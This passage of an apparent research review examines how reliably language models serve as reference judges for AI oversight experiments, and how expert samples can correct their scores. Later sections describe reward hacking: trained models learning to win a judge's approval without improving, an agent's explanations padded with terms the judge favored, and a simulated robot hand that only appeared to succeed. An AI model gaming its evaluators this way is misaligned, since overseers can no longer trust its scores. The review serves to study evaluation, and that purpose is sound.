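| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |
| Second human grader (50 answers) | 82.0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

The second human grader scored consistently with the first without seeing the first scores, so the rubric was clear enough for people to follow. The model judges did worse, although models like these solve high-school mathematics almost perfectly.

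Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini was off by at least two points. In 26 of them, Gemini and the expert disagreed about how serious an error was, often because Gemini gave credit for steps that followed from an earlier mistake. In another 20, Gemini was too lenient about gaps in the logic. Both problems are partly about marking conventions, which a judge with more detailed instructions might follow better. Rewriting the answers in a different style did not close the gap between student and model work.

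Testing a judge on model-written answers therefore doesn't show that it will grade people's answers accurately. If a model reference scores the written reasoning of both human and AI overseers, it may well make more mistakes when scoring the humans, which would make the comparison between the two groups less reliable.

### Judging research

The least favorable result comes from AI safety research, where researchers running oversight experiments would most like to use a model as the expert. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

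With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best result is barely distinguishable from luck, and the one below chance may be bad luck. The two tests do rule out a model reference as reliable as the human one, and they show no sign that newer models are getting closer to human reliability. Humans are also an imperfect standard here, since at 77% they would disagree with the label on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

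### Blind labels and approved drafts

Many papers call their reference "human-verified". This often means that a model wrote the labels and people approved them, which takes much less work than labelling from scratch but provides weaker evidence.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) report the two kinds of evidence separately in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, which few papers do. They built a benchmark for monitors that watch AI coding agents and flag decisions a user should check. A model drafted the reference answers and people reviewed them. In one part of the benchmark, the reviewers kept 486 of 500 drafts (97.2%) without changing their meaning. In another part, with 100 cases, they kept the model's choice of evidence in only 64 and its rating of how critical the decision was in 75.

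The first figure probably reflects good drafts rather than inattentive reviewers. Each draft described a change that the researchers' own pipeline had planted in a program, and tests had already confirmed what the change did. The lower figures come from real coding sessions, in which the model had to work out which decision a user later objected to. The reviewers changed many of those drafts, which suggests that they weren't approving everything.

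Better evidence comes from a second reviewer who did not see the first reviewer's labels or the final answers. The two reviewers agreed on 93.6% of the planted changes and 93.0% of the real sessions. They agreed on 92.4% of the items in a third part of the benchmark, but there both saw the model's proposals, so a persuasive mistake could have misled them both.

Discarding items can make a reference look more reliable than the model that wrote it. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a test for guards, which are models that block an AI agent's action if it breaks a rule. Claude Sonnet 5 proposed the actions and labelled them as compliant or violating. A program checked the rules, and one person reviewed each label. The researchers dropped cases that failed the review instead of correcting them. A reviewer then judged 100 of the remaining cases without seeing the labels,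 and agreed with the labels on 98 (kappa 0.96).

This is a proper blind check, but only of cases that had already survived two filters. Agreement looks weaker in the same project's training data, which no person had reviewed. The program could reach a verdict on 3,036 of those records, and Claude disagreed with it on 191, giving a kappa of about 0.86. More importantly, of the 1,095 actions that the program classed as violations, Claude labelled 180 (16%) as compliant. Nobody has settled who was right in all these cases. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks "do not establish that the resulting judgments are independent of Sonnet 5".

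We need better measurements of how much reviewers defer to a label they can see. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people shown a model's answer became much more likely to agree with it. *Confirmation bias* reports that looking things up doesn't necessarily help. In its second study, people without specialist knowledge read GPT-4's answers, then researched the questions online, and became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In its first study, reading arguments for both possible answers to a question improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall.

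The same paper reanalyses Bowman and colleagues' experiment and suggests that participants succeeded partly by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Experts may resist a wrong label better than these participants did, but their expertise is unlikely to protect them fully. *Confirmation bias* cites research that found the same bias when pathologists began using AI tools. A team could measure the effect on its own reviewers by showing the model's draft to a random half of them and comparing the two halves' labels. Asking every reviewer to record a label before opening the draft would avoid most of the problem, but it would lose the time that the draft was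 supposed to save.

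## Do the findings hold when human experts check a sample?

A model can agree with experts on most individual labels and still lead to a different finding than experts would, because a few errors in favor of one method may be enough to change how the methods rank. Researchers can test the finding by repeating the experiment with people, or they can have experts score a random sample of items and use those scores to correct the model's score.

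Small repeats with people have had mixed results. Human labels confirmed the ranking in Lightman and colleagues' experiment, but human judges found only about a fifth of the improvement in Zhou and colleagues' websites.

### Simulated raters and crowd workers

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides a template for repeating a whole experiment with human judges. Its aim was to compare ways of training a chatbot on preferences without paying for human ratings each time. Language models chose the better of two answers in one version of the experiment, and people did so in the other. In both versions, these choices were used to supply the training labels and to score the results.

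The simulated raters were 13 combinations of model and prompt. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in format and examples, and two told GPT-4 to prefer long or short answers. For training, the researchers replaced half of the labels with random ones, which flipped about a quarter of all labels. Without this noise, the simulated raters agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of comparisons, almost as often as another person did (66%).

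The table shows how often each chatbot's answers beat those of Davinci003. The first four methods use preferences for training, so their two columns differ in both the training labels and the scoring. The last two use only example answers, so their columns differ only in the scoring.

| Method | Simulated version, % | Human version, % |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0 | 50.7 |
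| Training on the best of many answers | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Training on the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| 52,000 example answers | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| 10,000 example answers | 36.7 | 44.3 |

The simulated and human versions rank these methods almost identically, with only one pair swapped. The rank correlation is 0.94, or 0.98 with existing models such as GPT-4 included. Reinforcement learning also improved on the model it started from, which was trained on 10,000 examples, by about the same amount in both versions (10.1 and 10.8 points). But the best method beat Davinci003 only in the human ratings, so a study that relied on the simulation would have reached a different conclusion about that comparison.

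The researchers left two other methods out of the human version because those methods had done badly during development. This comparison therefore could not show whether rejecting them based on the simulation was a mistake.

The simulated raters can also misjudge individual chatbots even when the two versions are highly correlated. When people scored the chatbot trained on the noisy simulated preferences, it beat Davinci003 only 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the model before this training. In the simulation, the same kind of training had added ten points. The simulation predicted well which method would work best with human labels, but it greatly overestimated the quality of the chatbot it had produced.

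### Why the simulation needed noise

The experiment also tested whether simulated raters reproduce overoptimization. With human ratings, win rates rose and then fell as optimization went on. The noisy pool of 13 raters reproduced this pattern, but a single GPT-4 prompt did not, although Dubois and colleagues report that it agreed with people more often than the pool did. A researcher using that prompt would have wrongly concluded that optimization could safely continue for much longer.

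The single prompt failed to reproduce overoptimization because it was too consistent. It almost always gave the same verdict when asked again, whereas people disagree with each other and with their own earlier choices. When the researchers tested the components separately, the 13 raters didn't produce overoptimization without flipped labels, but a single GPT-4 prompt with flipped labels did. They tried flipping 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced the effect. Because they had adjusted the simulation until it matched what they had seen with people, it didn't predict overoptimization independently.

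Overoptimization doesn't always require noisy labels, either. Gao and colleagues found it with perfectly consistent gold labels, perhaps because they optimized harder and used smaller reward models.

The raters in the human version were 16 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers whom the researchers selected for agreement with their own choices. The researchers later removed one worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. That rate suggests guessing, but it is slightly circular to use GPT-4 to screen the people checking a simulation built partly on GPT-4. Like the simulated raters, the workers tended to prefer longer answers. They judged everyday requests, so their ratings don't test whether a model could stand in for a specialist. The simulation also requires a model much stronger than the ones under study, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that developers of the strongest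 models won't have one.

### Repeats with users and physicians

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated a larger experiment on personalized chatbots. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which, then had GPT-4o play each person from a profile. The simulated users ranked the chatbots in broadly the same order as the people did. But they predicted individual people's choices far less accurately than those people's own consistency would allow, and the position of an answer influenced them more than it influenced the people. All four chatbots used Llama models, so GPT-4o could not favor its own answers. As in the earlier experiment, the human raters were ordinary users.

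The closest replication with human experts comes from medicine. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1,156 blinded comparisons from 149 physicians, who judged pairs of answers to questions from their own specialties. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialized clinical tool. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

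The physicians rated OpenEvidence best on all five qualities, and the model judges generally did too, but the rest of their rankings differed. Kendall's tau between the models' rankings and the physicians' averaged 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, where a negative value means that more pairs were reversed than matched. Combining the three models into a panel gave −0.067, which was worse than Gemini or Claude alone.

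The negative average taus imply that GPT-5.5 and the panel sometimes ranked a different system first than the physicians did. With four systems, a judge that agrees with the physicians on the best one has a tau of at least 0, even if it reverses the other three. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers on accuracy and usefulness, while the physicians ranked them last on every quality. The model judges also reported larger differences between systems than the physicians did.

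Some of the mismatch comes from disagreement among the physicians. Two physicians who judged the same pair agreed about 75% of the time. Their chance-corrected agreement was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the qualities, and only 0.09 on how easily an answer could be verified. They rated Claude and Gemini almost equal on accuracy, so the order of those two is mostly luck. GPT-5.5's last place on accuracy is much more certain, because it scored about 19 points below the next system.

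OpenEvidence, whose tool won the comparison, supplied most of the questions and sent out the surveys. The tool still led among physicians without an OpenEvidence account and on questions from HealthBench, but by a smaller margin. Feng and colleagues also compared finished systems without training any, so they repeated only the scoring half of an oversight experiment. Nobody seems to have published a full repeat in which specialists supply both the training labels and the scores.

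### Correcting the score with a sample

Repeating everything with experts would give up the savings from using a model as the reference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheaper option, based on an older method from survey sampling. Experts score a small random sample, and the researchers use those scores to measure how far off the model's scores are on average.

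Let $f$ be 1 if the overseer's verdict is right according to the model reference and 0 if not, and let $y$ be the same score according to experts. The model scores $N$ items, and both the model and the experts score $n$ others. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

The first part is the model's average score. Over many random samples, the second part averages out to the experts' mean score minus the model's. When the two are added, the model's mean cancels and the experts' mean remains. This works however bad the model is, although a bad model makes the estimate less precise. Because the two parts use separate items, their variances add:

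$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-f)}{n}}$$

Suppose an overseer scores 84% against the model reference on 2,000 items. On another 200 items, it scores 79% against the experts and 85% against the model. The expert-based score minus the model-based score, $y - f$, is −1 on 8% of these 200 items and +1 on 2%, so it averages −6 points. The corrected estimate is 84 − 6 = 78%.

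The variance of the differences is 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06² = 0.0964, and dividing it by 200 gives 0.000482. The variance of the model's scores is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.1344, and dividing it by 2,000 gives 0.000067. The square root of the sum of these two results is 0.0234, or about 2.3 points.

| Scores used | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only, 2,000 items | 84% | 0.8 points | 82.4–85.6% |
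| Experts only, 200 items | 79% | 2.9 points | 73.4–84.6% |
| Both | 78% | 2.3 points | 73.4–82.6% |

The model's scores alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong number, and scoring more items would narrow it without correcting that error. Experts alone would need to label about 300 items to match the precision of the combined estimate, so the 2,000 model scores replace about 100 expert labels.

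The differences also show how much the errors overlap. If each item has only two possible verdicts, the 8% are items that both the overseer and the reference got wrong, and the 2% are items that only the reference got wrong. The reference is thus wrong on 10% of items, and the overseer makes the same mistake on four-fifths of those. By the earlier formula, $r(2c-1)$, this inflates the score by 0.10 × 0.6, the same six points. Another overseer would share a different proportion of the errors and need its own correction, which the researchers could calculate from the same expert answers.

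Even so, 200 labels aren't enough for close comparisons. If two overseers each have a standard error of 2.3 points and the researchers test them on separate items, the gap between their scores must be about 6.5 points to be statistically significant. Testing both on the same items usually helps, because some of the luck in choosing items affects both scores equally.

### How many labels a model can save

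The basic formula gives the model's scores full weight, which isn't always best. A refinement multiplies them by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to minimize the variance of the estimate. In the worked case the best weight is about 0.70, and the estimate with 200 expert labels is then as precise as one from about 340 expert labels alone.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how far this can go. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the expert's score and the model's score on the same item. If scores are simply right or wrong and the items are random samples, no unbiased method that uses only these scores can multiply the value of the expert labels by more than

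$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

no matter how many items the model scores. In the worked case, $\rho^2$ is about 0.46, so the limit is 1.85 and the 200 labels can never be worth more than about 370. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a matching rule of thumb, that a model explaining half of the variation in the outcome roughly halves the labels needed. Its formulas become unreliable below about 20 labels.

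Dorner and colleagues' better-known result concerns strong systems. If the judge grades answers correctly at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system answers correctly, $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5, so a correction can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

Suppose, for example, that a system is right on 95 of 100 items and the judge marks 90 of the 100 correctly. In the most favorable case, the judge catches all five of the system's errors, and its ten mistakes are all correct answers that it rejects. Two-thirds of the answers it rejects are then correct. The limit is 1.42, so 200 expert labels could replace at most 285. A judge that passes every answer would agree with experts on 95% of these items but would not reduce the number of expert labels needed, because it gives every answer the same score.

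The theorem applies when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. Dorner and colleagues show that the limit rises from two to four if the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the system. Judges with extra information, such as a hidden list of what the user wanted, may reach that level. In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. The limit was always below two on MT-Bench, and also on the multiple-choice test MMLU except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

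Oversight experiments usually evaluate the overseer, which starts out weaker than the reference. The factor-of-two limit may not apply at that stage. It starts to apply when an assistant's help makes the overseer as accurate as the reference, so an oversight method becomes more expensive to evaluate when it succeeds.

### A correction in use

Divekar (2026) applied the correction to product search at Amazon in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*. The method, PRECISE, estimates the share of relevant products among the top results. People label each product separately, but the score is calculated for the whole query, so PRECISE first combines the model's probabilities for the individual products.

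On a public benchmark, 30 human-labelled queries gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would have given. Those judgments cost $946, a high price for the equivalent of 18 more labels, but judging only 3,000 queries gave nearly the same precision and would have cost about $47 at the same rate. Judging more than about 100 queries per human label brought little further benefit.

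Divekar also used PRECISE to rank two new versions of a live search system and the existing one, with 100 human labels that took experts two hours. The model's uncorrected scores were too high for all three versions and couldn't distinguish between them. The corrected scores ranked them, and a test on real customers confirmed the order, with the best version raising daily sales by about 4%. This is good independent evidence because sales don't depend on the model's scores or the experts' labels, but a random guess would put three versions in the right order one time in six. *PRECISE* (2026), the full paper, also reports reliable estimates from as few as 100 labelled queries.

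### Fifteen directories out of 54

Other projects use a model to extend a small set of expert scores but don't correct the result. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, needed reference scores for the quality of code in 54 software directories. Senior engineers scored 15 of them from 1 to 5 and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to score the other 39.

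Wahi warns against giving language models the final say, but admits that the benchmark is "the arrangement we spend the rest of the paper arguing against". Wahi says the alternative was to have no benchmark. This is more candid than most descriptions of reference labels, although the paper still calls all 54 directories "expert-labeled" elsewhere.

The reference combines scores from engineers and a model, which makes one result hard to interpret. Wahi tuned a judge on 15 directories, and it gave exactly the human score on 80% of them but matched the reference on only 51.9% of the full set. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. If the 15 directories are the ones the engineers scored, the judge matched 12 of those and 16 of the remaining 39, or 41%. It could have done worse on the 39 because the code was unfamiliar, but also because their reference scores came from a model that may score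 differently from the engineers.

The 15 human scores can't settle this, because they were also used to tune the model that scored the rest. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, call this reuse double-dipping and show that it produces confidence intervals that are too narrow. A model usually matches the scores used to tune it more closely than it matches new ones, so the 0.3-point difference probably understates its error on the other 39 directories. Having engineers score a random sample of those 39 would give a fair measure of the model's error, though a small sample would give only a rough one.

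### What no correction repairs

A correction assumes that the experts' sample represents the rest of the items. Suppose half of the 2,000 items in the worked case are easy and half are hard, and the reference overstates the overseer's score by 2 points on the easy ones and 10 on the hard ones. The right correction is the average, 6 points. If busy experts label only easy items, they will find an overstatement of only 2 points, so the estimate will be 82% instead of 78%, and the standard error will not reflect this bias.

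Researchers can include more hard items in the sample, as long as they know each item's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. It is much harder to correct for experts skipping the cases they can't decide. Song and colleagues found that when labels were missing for reasons that depended on the unseen answers, every method they tested was biased, including using the expert labels alone.

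A correction also leaves in any mistakes the experts tend to make, because it estimates what they would have said about all the items. If experts are wrong on 5% of items in the worked case, the overseer's true accuracy could be up to five points above or below the score their labels give it, in addition to the sampling error. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that two correction methods did better on average than a small expert sample alone, but it treated the expert labels as correct and acknowledged that real ones can be unreliable.

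On some tasks, human experts often disagree with each other. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), three meteorologists labelled 100 claims from weather reports as supported, refuted or neutral, and any two gave the same label on only 46% to 57% of the claims. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts who compared the same AI-written research reports agreed with each other 58% of the time. Having several experts label each item reduces the effect of random disagreement but doesn't remove the mistakes they share. If the experts see the model's verdict first, any error they approve is recorded as agreement, so a correction based on the sample will be too small.

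Mistakes can also enter after the experts have finished. In one of Wahi's other projects, a software bug reversed some human reviewers' verdicts on contracts. An automated optimizer then deleted correct tax rules from an AI agent's instructions because following them had lowered the score. A correction based on the reversed verdicts would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

Training a model on the reference's verdicts causes a different problem, because the model's answers change and the old correction may no longer fit them. Suppose the 84% and the corrected 78% are a supervised model's scores before this training, and the reference's score then rises to 95%. Subtracting the old six points gives 89%. But if the model has only learned to get favorable verdicts from the reference, experts would still score it at 78%, and the correction should be 17 points.

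Wahi describes a real case of this kind, in which an optimizer filled an agent's explanations with terms that the judge favored. The pass rate for the agent's reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) leaves correcting for such shifts in answer style to future work.

Experts therefore need to label a new random sample of answers from the trained model. The formula then works again, but it will probably save fewer labels, because the reference agrees with the experts less once the model has learned to exploit it. New labels won't help if the model has also learned to produce answers that mislead the experts, as with the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp the ball.
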